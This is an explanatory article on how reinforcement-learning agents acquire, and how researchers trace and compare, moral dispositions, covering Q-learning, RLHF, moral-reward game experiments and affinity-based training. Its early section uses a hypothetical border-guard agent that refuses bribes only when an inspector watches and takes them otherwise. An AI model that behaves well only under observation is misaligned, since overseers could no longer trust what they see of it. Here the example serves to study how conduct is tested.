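# Tracing, explaining and comparing the moral dispositions that artificial agents learn

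## What is meant by an agent's learned moral disposition

An artificial agent's learned moral disposition is a lasting tendency to choose in a certain way when something morally important is at stake, including in situations that have not yet arisen. The tendency comes from training, not from a rule that a programmer wrote. A program that plays a border guard may have such a disposition whether it refuses every bribe or takes bribes whenever nobody is watching. Such agents learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that bring in more of it. Designers choose the reward but not the conduct that earns it, so they often have to study the trained agent to find out what it has learned to do.

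### A thermostat that learns

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the agent observes its state, which here is the temperature, and chooses whether to have the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, the agent settles on something like "heat below 70°F, otherwise don't". A strategy is a description like this one, which a person can follow.

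The agent does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. To illustrate its effect, suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, heating raises the temperature by two degrees per step, leaving the heater off lowers it by two, and the reward depends on the temperature at the end of the step. From 65°F, switching the heater on takes the room to 67°F and then 69°F, after which it can alternate between 71°F and 69°F indefinitely. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and the return is 9. If the agent leaves the heater off for one step first, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, and the return is 7.29.

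Those two figures are Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward (discounted, in this case) that an agent expects if it takes a given action in a given situation and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the largest one. It has to learn them, though, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update that a common algorithm, Q-learning, makes after every step:

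$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state that follows, and $\alpha$ a learning rate that sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If every Q-value starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.1$, the Q-value of heating at 67°F rises to 0.1 the first time the heater takes the room from 67°F to 69°F. The next time the agent heats at 65°F, it still earns no reward, but it reaches a state that now has some value, so the Q-value of heating at 65°F rises to 0.009. Repeated updates spread value backwards in this way from the reward to the choices that lead to it. An agent can therefore learn a firm preference for an act that no designer rewarded, because of what usually followed it.

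A training run is one complete training of an agent from a given start, and checkpoints are copies of the agent that researchers save along the way. Training involves many random choices, since the agent has to try actions that it does not currently rate highest. The seed is the number that fixes these choices. Two runs with the same reward and different seeds can end in different policies. For example, in a room at exactly 70°F, heating leads to 72°F and not heating leads to 68°F, both of which earn the point. The agent may therefore learn to heat there in one run and not to heat in another, with identical scores. If every episode starts at 65°F, the room never reaches an even-numbered temperature. The entries for 66°F or 70°F then keep their starting values, so training does not determine what the agent would do there.

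### When the agent is a language model

A table works only for small worlds. In larger ones, a neural network takes the state as input and produces the Q-values or the action probabilities, and nobody can read the policy from its weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes further differences for language models. Unlike the thermostat, which starts from nothing, a language model starts with many abilities and tendencies from pretraining on a large amount of text. Its situation is a prompt and its action is a whole answer. In the standard setup, the answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is one step, one score and usually no discounting. Conversations and other tasks with many turns are more like the thermostat's case.

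The reward also has a different origin. In reinforcement learning from human feedback it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons between answers, and which is at best a stand-in for what people want. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

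where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. What comes out is a compromise between the reward and whatever the model was inclined to do beforehand.

This training seldom has just one stage. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT (2022) on about 10,000 example answers, then trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million example answers, then on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with answers that a program could check. Later recipes have more stages, or combine the skills of several specialist models in one.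 So when a language model declines to help with a fraud, the refusal may come from the pretraining text, the example answers, the comparisons or the reinforcement learning, and the finished model's conduct alone is not enough to determine which.

### From conduct to disposition

Philosophers' standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object doesn't have to actually behave in any particular way to have a disposition. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in those circumstances.

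That analysis has well-known counterexamples, and one of them also applies to machines. A glass wrapped in padding would not break if struck, yet it seems no less fragile than before. Similarly, if a software filter blocks every bribe a guard agent tries to accept, the agent never takes a bribe but is still disposed to. Some philosophers reply that the padded glass has only a narrower disposition, to break when struck *without* padding. Whether or not they are right, specifying the conditions is good practice for anyone studying agents, because "refuses a bribe when no filter is running and no inspector is present" can be tested, while "honest" names no conditions to test.

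Two agents can have the same count of good acts but different moral dispositions. Suppose that two guard agents work a month of simulated shifts with an inspector always in the room, and each refuses all 200 bribes that travellers offer it. The first agent's policy is to refuse regardless of who is present, while the second's is to refuse in front of an inspector and accept otherwise. Another month of the same shifts would not distinguish them, but a shift without an inspector would. A count of bad acts can also suggest a disposition that an agent lacks. An agent tries actions at random during training, so a few accepted bribes in the log may reflect exploration rather than a settled tendency.

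People judge one another's character in much the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells friends the truth but regularly lies to parents and teachers, and so is not an honest person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) adds that motives matter too. A trader who deals fairly only for fear of being caught does not act as an honest person does, and it would be reckless to credit anyone with a virtue because of a series of similar acts, especially without knowing their reasons.

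Writers on artificial agents also require moral dispositions to be stable. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) treats ethics as policy-level habits that stay relatively stable when incentives, partners or contexts change, and proposes testing agents by changing each of these. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) argues similarly that answers evaluators approve of are not enough to show that a language model's values will last when incentives change.

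The working definition is narrower than human virtue, which also includes what a person notices, values and feels. Whether a machine could have any of that is a separate philosophical dispute. The definition covers bad dispositions as well as good ones, so the second guard has a moral disposition, and a fairly precise one. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can copy an agent, put the copies in a thousand situations that are new to it and record what each one does, though they still have to think of the right situations.

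### The border guard and the right reasons

The guard comes from the video game *Papers, Please* (2013), in which the player is an immigration officer in the fictional country of Arstotzka. The player earns a salary for correct decisions about travellers' documents and is penalised for wrong ones. The salary pays for the family's rent, food and other needs, and family members fall ill and eventually die if it runs short. Some travellers without valid papers offer bribes, and some of these travellers are spies for revolutionaries. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) proposed training agents on dilemmas like these. They liked that the game does not label its moral choices. The player may process around 30 travellers before the first real test of loyalty, and the conflict builds up through small, repeated decisions. This gradual build-up suits both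 reinforcement learning and Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice.

For illustration, Vishwanath and colleagues sketched a simplified version with three states (office, restaurant, home) and eight actions (allow or deny entry, feed the family or not, heat the home or not, accept or reject a bribe). Bribes concern honesty, while food and heat concern compassion. The agent would take in and put out only numbers, with no concept of a family or a border. The story helps people make sense of those numbers. A policy for this world fits in a table of 24 probabilities, many of which serve no purpose, such as those for heating the home from the office. The table is easy to read but too small to capture the difference between the two guards above, because it has a single entry for accepting a bribe at the office and no way to record who is watching. Vishwanath and colleagues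 wanted a richer world, in which a relative's illness, for instance, could alter the choice. Two of them, Ajay Vishwanath and Christian Omlin, have since run an experiment in a game-like setting of this kind with varying chances of arrest, which Ghasemi and Crowley describe as still highly simplified.

On Aristotle's account, a virtuous person does the right thing in the right situation for the right reasons, so good conduct alone is not enough. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore concluded that an agent can be called virtuous only if its decisions are open to scrutiny. They also doubted that reward should be the agent's only guide, and favoured affinity-based training, which draws the agent's choices towards a pattern that the designers set in advance. It is less clear what counts as a reason in a program than in a person. The nearest equivalent is probably the feature of the situation that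 makes the difference to the choice, together with the expected rewards that give that feature its weight.

Vishwanath and colleagues used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Two of them, Maree and Omlin, distinguished the corresponding ideas the same year in *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022). They defined an interpretation as a person's reasoning about how a model behaves, and an explanation as a symbolic representation of how the model works. For example, "This guard is honest" is an interpretation, while a list of rules that reproduces the guard's choices is an explanation. For an agent with a small table, the table is already an explanation, so only the interpretation takes work.

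Their own example was five agents that invested money, each with a built-in preference for assets that matched a personality trait. The conscientious agent's preference for property was easy to interpret as caution. However, the agents also took fewer risks as the customer aged. Nothing in their objective called for this, and the interpretation could not explain it. A symbolic model of the five policies showed that the choices depended mostly on the age of the portfolio and much less on market conditions. This only partly explains the behaviour, because it identifies the input that the choices depend on but not how training produced that dependence.

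### Tracing, explaining and comparing

Biologists have long distinguished the mechanism that produces a behaviour from the development of that behaviour. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a page on the study of machine behaviour, borrows this distinction from a scheme by the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. The study of learned dispositions similarly involves explaining the mechanism behind a disposition, tracing how it developed, and comparing it between agents.

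Tracing a tendency means finding out when it arose and what produced it. If a guard accepts bribes at its 10,000-shift checkpoint and refuses them at its 20,000-shift checkpoint, the change happened between the two. To test whether arrests caused it, a researcher can retrain the guard from the earlier checkpoint with the arrests removed.

Explaining a disposition means finding out what produces the choices of the agent as it is now. For example, a researcher might ask whether the guard's refusal depends on the inspector, the size of the bribe or the guard's savings. Most of the methods in Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers explain agents in this way. Some explain a whole policy, some a stretch of behaviour and some a single action, and researchers have no agreed way of classifying them.

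Comparing means identifying what differs between agents trained under different reward settings (the reward function and its weights), or under the same setting with different random seeds. It requires several runs of each setting, because a difference between just two agents could come from either the reward setting or chance.

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. Two guards could learn to refuse bribes for different reasons, one because bribes led to arrest and the other because every bribe carried a fine. Their final policies could be identical, so comparing their choices would show no difference, and a list of rules describing one guard would also describe the other. If training then continued in a world where the police no longer made arrests, the first guard would begin to take bribes, but the second would not, because it would still be fined for each one.

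## Reading a strategy from an agent's choices

When an agent faces only a handful of situations, a researcher can write down everything it would do. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of this kind on rewards taken from moral theories. Their main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet round after round. In each round both choose, at the same moment and without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own points first:

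| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

### Four situations, sixteen strategies

The agents remembered only the previous round, so they could find themselves in four situations. A strategy without any randomness assigns one move to each situation, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Game theorists have names for several of them (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

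| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit for tat copies the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the agent's own last move if it earned 3 or 4 points and switches otherwise.

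Tennant and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, so each agent stored eight Q-values, one for each of the two moves in each of the four situations. Reading the strategy means finding the move with the higher Q-value in each situation. If the two values are equal, the agent's move depends on how the program breaks ties.

Watching the agent play reveals less than the table does. Two agents that cooperate with each other in every round stay in the first situation, where half of the sixteen strategies prescribe cooperation. Always cooperate, tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift would produce identical records. To tell them apart, a researcher has to put the agent in the other three situations, for instance by pairing it with a partner that defects.

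### Moral theories as rewards

Write $r_M$ for the agent's payoff in the current round and $r_O$ for the partner's. The selfish agent's reward is just its own payoff:

$$R_{\text{selfish}} = r_M$$

The utilitarian agent's reward is the total for both players:

$$R_{\text{utilitarian}} = r_M + r_O$$

The deontological agent has a duty not to defect against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and pays a penalty for breaking it:

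$$R_{\text{deontological}} = \begin{cases} -5 & \text{if the agent defects and the partner's last move was to cooperate} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two further rewards stand for virtues. One measures how equal the payoffs are, and the other is a bonus for cooperating with anyone:

$$R_{\text{equality}} = 1 - \frac{|r_M - r_O|}{r_M + r_O} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{kindness}} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if the agent cooperates} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

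Tennant and colleagues chose the number 5 because it is close to the largest payoff in any of their games. They acknowledged that these rewards are very simplified versions of ethical systems, and the kindness reward in particular does not depend on whether cooperating helps anybody.

The simplest way to see what each reward encourages is to imagine a partner that never changes its behaviour. Nothing the agent does now can then affect what the partner does later, so comparing the rewards for a single round is enough to find the better move. For example, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 points and leaves the partner with 1. The total is 5, and the equality reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The full set is:

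| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When the partner always cooperates, all four moral agents get a higher reward for cooperating. An observer who saw the agents play only such partners could distinguish the selfish agent from the rest but could not tell the moral agents apart. A partner that always defects is more informative, because the equality agent should defect, the utilitarian and kind agents should still cooperate, and the deontological agent has no reason to prefer either action.

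Even the defecting partner doesn't separate utilitarianism from kindness. To do that, one has to change the payoffs. If mutual defection paid 2.7 points each, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting against a defector would produce a total of 5.4 against 5 for cooperating. A utilitarian agent should then defect, while a kind one should carry on cooperating. (Whether conduct can ever identify a reward uniquely is a more general problem, with its own mathematics.)

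### What the trained agents did

In the main experiments, both players learned at the same time. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times, with different seeds and starting situations, for 10,000 rounds per run. All Q-values started at 0, the learning rate was 0.01, and the discount factor was 0.9. The share of random moves fell linearly from 100% to zero over each run, so about half of all moves were random. The main results therefore describe only the final round, when exploration had stopped.

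The agents also played the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the volunteer's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2, so a selfish player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. In the stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate, and the other payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a selfish player does best by matching its partner.

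The team also trained a mixed agent, whose reward weighted equality and kindness equally. In the table below, "cooperative agents" means the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents, which behaved almost identically.

| Outcome in the final round | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish and cooperative agent both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
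| Selfish agent defects against a cooperative one | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent defected against every partner in every run. The equality agent defected against the selfish agent in every run, as the one-round rewards suggest. It also defected against the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, which the one-round rewards do not suggest, but this defection disappeared with longer training. Partly because of those runs, the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards did.

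In the stag hunt, the selfish agent defected in up to 43% of runs, even though its cooperative partners always cooperated by the end and cooperating with such a partner gives a payoff of 5, compared with 4 for defecting. But it always learned to cooperate when it trained against a program that cooperated from the first round.

The difference probably comes from early training, when a learning partner still moves at random. Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability $p$. In the stag hunt, the selfish agent's average gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

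$$[5p + (1-p)] - [4p + 2(1-p)] = 2p - 1$$

which is zero when $p$ is one half. The same expression gives its gain from *defecting* in the volunteer's dilemma. In both games, then, the agent starts with no signal about which move is better. In the prisoner's dilemma defecting is one point better at any $p$, so the signal is there from the beginning, and the selfish agent learned the same thing in all 100 runs.

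An early lead in Q-value can also reinforce itself. The Q-values start at zero and have far to rise (3 points a round are worth 30 in total at this discount factor), and each update closes only 1% of the gap to its target. Whichever move the agent makes more often gets more updates, so its Q-value rises faster and the agent makes it even more often. By the time the partner's behavior has stabilized, the agent may rarely try the alternative.

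The mixed agent fits this account. Its reward weights equality by $\beta$ and kindness, rescaled to a maximum of 1, by $1-\beta$. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns $0.4\beta + (1-\beta)$ and defecting earns $\beta$, so the agent should switch to defection once $\beta$ passes 0.625. Tennant and colleagues found, however, that only values of $\beta$ above 0.8 protected it from exploitation. While the partner moves at random, the equality part of the reward is the same on average for both moves, so kindness alone determines which move leads early on.

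Another set of runs confirms that the early rounds matter. The team gave the agents a constant 5% of random moves instead, and paired each with another of the same type in the prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish agents now ended in mutual defection in only a third of runs; in the rest, one exploited the other. Pairs of utilitarian agents ended in each of the four possible combinations of moves about a quarter of the time. Tennant and colleagues traced this to agents that updated quickly at the start and then stayed stuck. The deontological and kind agents cooperated under both schedules. So the same utilitarian reward can produce reliable cooperation or nearly random outcomes, depending on the schedule of random moves, which has nothing to do with morality.

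Tit for tat is a harder test because an agent's choice affects the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating with tit for tat gives 3 + 0.9 × 3 + … = 30 points, and settling into mutual defection gives 20. An agent that took proper account of the future would therefore cooperate, even if its reward were purely selfish, but the selfish agent defected in every run. In the stag hunt, it ended half its runs against tit for tat in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection. In the volunteer's dilemma, it was the exploiter in half of the final rounds and the victim in the other half, as it would be if it alternated between the two moves. An agent that considered only the current round would do the same in all three games. These agents' discount factor did give weight to future rewards, however, and early entrenchment is again a likely cause.

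What an agent learns can also depend on which other agents it learns with. In pairs, no moral agent ever led the selfish agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), which put many kinds of agent together in one population, found that certain moral types could steer selfish agents towards more cooperation. So although the selfish agent did learn to always defect in its pairings, that is a poor guide to what the same reward produces among other agents.

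### A deontological agent that cooperates too much

In the 2023 experiments, the deontological agent cooperated with the selfish agent in every run of the prisoner's dilemma, although the selfish agent always defected by the end. This doesn't follow from the published reward, because once the selfish agent defects, the duty no longer applies and neither move carries a penalty.

The Q-values can be worked out exactly. Cooperating always earns 0, and an agent can avoid every future penalty by continuing to cooperate, so the best possible future is also worth 0. Defecting after the partner's defection also earns 0, and the best possible future is the same. All these Q-values start at 0, and every update leaves them there. Cooperating and defecting are therefore tied after the partner defects, and if the program breaks ties at random, the agent should defect about half the time.

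The agent did defect against a fixed program that always defects. The paper's appendix reports mutual defection in half of those runs and explains that the reward allows the agent "to play randomly against a defector", but it doesn't explain why the agent never defected against a selfish learner.

Exploration alone can't be the reason. Unlike a fixed defector, a selfish learner sometimes cooperates while exploring. But under the published rule, the deontological agent learns from those moves only not to defect after cooperation. They don't break the tie between its actions after defection.

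Tie-breaking is a better candidate, since a program that broke ties in favour of cooperation would produce the result with the selfish agent. But it would also have made the agent cooperate with the fixed defector. Tennant and colleagues ran the experiments with fixed partners first, so they could have changed the tie-breaking in between. Another result from the first batch makes this unlikely. When the partner moved at random, the agent should have faced a tie after every defection, and with random tie-breaking it should have been defecting at the end of roughly a quarter of runs. According to the appendix, the moral agents always cooperated with this partner, except the equality agent.

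All three results would make sense if the program differed slightly from the formula and penalised defection when the partner cooperated in the *same* round, not the previous one. Any partner that sometimes cooperates, including a selfish learner in its exploratory phase, would then trigger penalties in all four situations, pushing the Q-value of defecting below zero in each. Later updates would shrink the gap by 1% at a time but never close it, so cooperating, with a Q-value of exactly 0, would always rank higher. A partner that always defects would never trigger the penalty, so the two actions would stay tied.

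Inspecting the trained Q-tables could confirm or refute this conjecture. Under the published rule, the entries for defecting after a partner's defection are exactly 0, and the agent's patience with a defector would be an accident of tie-breaking that a different program could reverse without changing the reward. Under the alternative, those entries are slightly negative, and the agent would have learned its patience from penalties it received while its partner was still cooperating.

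### Rebuilding the table for a language model

In a game this small, a researcher can build a table of a language model's strategy from its answers, since the model has no table of Q-values to inspect. The researcher describes the game and the previous round in a prompt, asks the model for a move, and repeats the question many times for each of the four situations. Each entry in the table estimates the probability that the model cooperates in that situation. If the model cooperates in 14 trials out of 20, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Twenty trials are therefore enough to distinguish a habitual cooperator from a habitual defector, but not a cooperation rate of 70% from one of 80%.

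Researchers have since used moral rewards like these to fine-tune a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They tracked its strategy during training by sorting its moves according to the partner's last move, which gives four curves: cooperation after cooperation, cooperation after defection, defection after cooperation and defection after defection. The two defection curves come to dominate when the model is learning to defect unconditionally. When it is learning tit for tat, only the curves for cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection remain.

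Such curves can be misleading because they combine what the model does with how often it has the chance to do it. Suppose the partner cooperated in 90 of the last 100 rounds, and the model answered nine of the partner's ten defections with defection. Defection after defection then makes up only 9% of all rounds, which looks negligible, even though the model retaliated 90% of the time when the partner defected. A partner that plays tit for tat makes the problem worse, since a model that always cooperates will never see it defect.

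The same researchers showed that moral fine-tuning can undo a strategy as well as create one. They let a model develop a selfish strategy, which it unlearned when they trained it with a moral reward. They also tested the fine-tuned models on four other games with different payoffs, and certain moral strategies carried over. Such strategies may only appear to carry over, because a model that has merely learned to answer with a particular label will look cooperative in every game where that label stands for cooperation. Swapping the labels, or using a game in which the other move produces the larger total payoff, would show whether the model is responding to the payoffs.

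Transfer beyond simple games seems to depend on which games the model learned from. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned a language model on purely numerical games with explicit moral rewards and no moral language, which reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and not after training on two-player games of reciprocity. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability. So even an easily read strategy in a two-player dilemma is weak evidence about what a model will do in other settings.

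How researchers present a game and score the moves also affects the result. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave language models the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, each with a story about privacy, green production or honest reporting under a contract, or with no story. Some versions added a risk to the agent's survival. The study paired models with each other and with programs that always cooperated or always defected, much as Tennant and colleagues had done with their small agents. Moral conduct varied with the story and the survival risk, and every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game.

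The scoring may explain part of that last difference. A public goods game allows partial contributions, so a model that gives half can receive half the full morality score, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it must either cooperate or defect. To isolate this effect, the study also calculated the scores counting only full contributions as moral.

A table for a language model therefore describes its strategy under only one wording and one set of payoffs. The table also soon becomes too large to fill, or for a person to read, as the prompt shows more rounds. If it shows the last five rounds instead of one, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories, and 20 trials of each would take 20,480 answers. The number of strategies without randomness rises from 16 to 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number.

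## Replacing a trained network with a model people can read

A table with 1,024 rows is already hard to read, and a neural network can face more situations than anyone could list. There are two main ways to get a readable strategy from such an agent. Designers can build a known tendency into the network during training, so they can describe part of its conduct in advance. Researchers can also fit a surrogate model to a trained network, using a simple model that reproduces the network's choices in a form people can follow.

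### Building the tendency in

In affinity-based training, which Maree and Omlin developed, designers write down the conduct they want as a prior, a list of how often the agent should take each action. Training then subtracts a penalty from the expected reward when the agent's own frequencies differ from the prior:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[p_j - \pi_0(a_j)\bigr]^2$$

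Here $p_j$ is the average frequency with which the agent takes action $a_j$, $\pi_0(a_j)$ is that action's frequency in the prior, and $M$ is the number of actions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent should give up to stay close to the prior.

For the border guard, Vishwanath and colleagues suggested a prior that favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5% of the time. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the guard only ever chooses whether to accept a bribe, and that the prior is to accept 5% of them. If the guard accepts a share $p$, the penalty $L$ comes to $(p - 0.05)^2$. If a bribe is worth $b$ on average, after allowing for the risk of arrest, training maximises

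$$J = bp - \lambda (p - 0.05)^2,$$

which is largest at $p = 0.05 + b/(2\lambda)$, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With $b = 1$, the guard accepts 55% of bribes when $\lambda$ is 1, 10% when it is 10 and 5.5% when it is 100. It gets closer to the prior as $\lambda$ grows but never quite reaches it.

When arrests are common and $b = -1$, a guard that follows the reward alone refuses every bribe. By the same formula, a guard with $\lambda = 100$ still accepts 4.5% of them, because the prior acceptance rate is 5%. Designers who want a guard that never takes bribes have to set that prior rate to zero.

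In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) describe their earlier experiment with a game modelled on *Papers, Please*. Affinity-based training steered the agent towards refusing bribes and feeding the family whenever possible, while still saving some of its salary. Ghasemi and Crowley report the pattern that the formula predicts: the frequency of the virtuous action rose with $\lambda$ and approached the prior when $\lambda$ was large, and training pulled the agent towards the prior across different chances of arrest.

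The result shows that designers can control how often an agent does something. It is weaker evidence of honesty, since a large enough $\lambda$ would make the agent follow a dishonest prior just as closely. Ghasemi and Crowley note that the outcome was sensitive to the combination of $\lambda$ and prior, and Vishwanath and Omlin concede that the game had only one moral dilemma and few actions.

A simpler agent illustrates how much a prior reveals about conduct. *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Maree's doctoral dissertation (2023), describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a destination. Its prior was 0% left turns, 40% straight on and 60% right turns, on the premise that right turns are safer than left turns. When the destination lay to the left, the agent made a series of right turns where one left turn would have been shorter. When the destination lay straight ahead, it didn't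 turn at all. The prior therefore describes the agent's avoidance of left turns well, but not how often it turns right on any particular journey. An action can have an average frequency of zero only if the agent never takes it, so a prior of zero applies to every situation, but a prior of 5% or 60% doesn't specify when the agent will take the action.

### Two guards that each take five bribes

Suppose that travellers offer a guard 100 bribes, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 credits. A random guard takes five of them at random, and a selective guard takes the five largest. Both accept 5%, so both match the prior exactly and have a penalty of zero. The random guard has a 5% chance of accepting any given bribe, whereas the selective guard is honest up to 95 credits and corrupt above that. The selective guard collects 490 credits, and the random guard about 250 on average.

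Training with the objective above would favour the selective guard, because both guards incur the same penalty but the selective one earns more reward. The marginal penalty for accepting more bribes is $2\lambda(p - 0.05)$, so the best policy is to accept every bribe worth more than that and refuse the rest. A prior that looks like a small allowance for human weakness therefore teaches the agent to accept any bribe that is large enough.

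This depends on averaging the agent's choices over all situations before comparing them with the prior, as the formula does. If a program instead makes the comparison in each situation and then averages the penalties, the probability of accepting a bribe worth $b$ becomes $0.05 + b/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, that is about 5% for the smallest bribe and 5.5% for the largest, so the agent behaves almost like the random guard. Maree's pseudocode for the training step compares the network's output with the prior but doesn't show whether to average the output first. Two programmers could therefore both implement "a 5% affinity for bribes" and produce agents with different dispositions.

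One remedy is a prior that depends on the situation. Vishwanath and colleagues imagined a guard that considers bravery half the time when a relative is sick, and more often when the relative is dying. Vishwanath and Omlin have now tried this in a version of the board game *Fog of Love*, in which two players are in a relationship. In each of a game's 100 scenes, each player picks one of three options, which raise or lower scores for traits such as discipline and gentleness. Each player has private goals for some traits, and both need 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship. They earn these points most easily by picking the same option as their partner.

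The prior for gentleness, for example, follows a short rule. If the player is still short of its gentleness goal and an option would move it in the right direction, the prior gives that option a probability of, say, 60% and the others 20% each. Vishwanath and Omlin compared such agents with agents that had no affinity, and with agents that leaned towards an option by its number alone:

| Affinity of both players | Goals achieved | Average reward |
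|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 29.7 |
| Option 2, whatever it contains | 69% | 23.7 |
| Gentleness | 63% | 31.5 |
| Satisfaction | 65% | −8.0 |

Players with an affinity for gentleness reached gentleness goals 98% of the time. Those with an affinity for satisfaction reached the satisfaction goal 95% of the time, compared with 8% for players with no affinity. However, this required a $\lambda$ of 1,000, whereas the other traits required 5.

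The players that leaned towards option 2 had the highest success rate in the table. The game fills the options at random, so a preference for option 2 has no moral content. It only makes the players choose the same option more often, which earns satisfaction. The other success rates also need careful interpretation, because they count goals reached by the end of the game. An agent can reach its gentleness goal without following the rule in every scene, so a 98% success rate doesn't mean that the rule correctly describes 98% of its choices.

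### One number for each virtue

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) made the agent's structure readable rather than its average conduct. In the general design, each virtue has its own network, which handles the situations that call for that virtue. In the simulation, each network is reduced to a single number between −1 and 1.

A hundred agents live on an island without food and cross bridges to four other islands, only one of which has food at any time. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water. An agent's courage determines whether it tries to rescue others, its generosity determines whether it shares food with beggars, and its honesty determines whether it tells others where the food is. The situation is a tragedy of the commons, because each agent does best in the short run by refusing to help, but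 everyone suffers if they all refuse.

For each agent that falls into the water, the simulation draws a current strength $s$ between −1 and 1, and a passer-by attempts a rescue if its courage score is greater than $s$. The attempt succeeds with probability $(1-s)/2$, and if it fails, both agents drown. An attempt loses $2 \times (1+s)/2 = 1+s$ lives on average, while leaving the swimmer to drown loses one. Attempts save lives when $s$ is below zero, so the best courage score for the two of them is exactly 0, a literal version of Aristotle's mean between cowardice and recklessness. Agents below 0 leave some people to drown whom they could probably have saved, and agents above it attempt some rescues that will probably kill them both.

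The other two scores, generosity and honesty, are less informative than they look. An agent gives food to a beggar if its generosity is above 0, so agents with generosity scores of 0.1 and 0.9 respond identically. The same is true of honesty.

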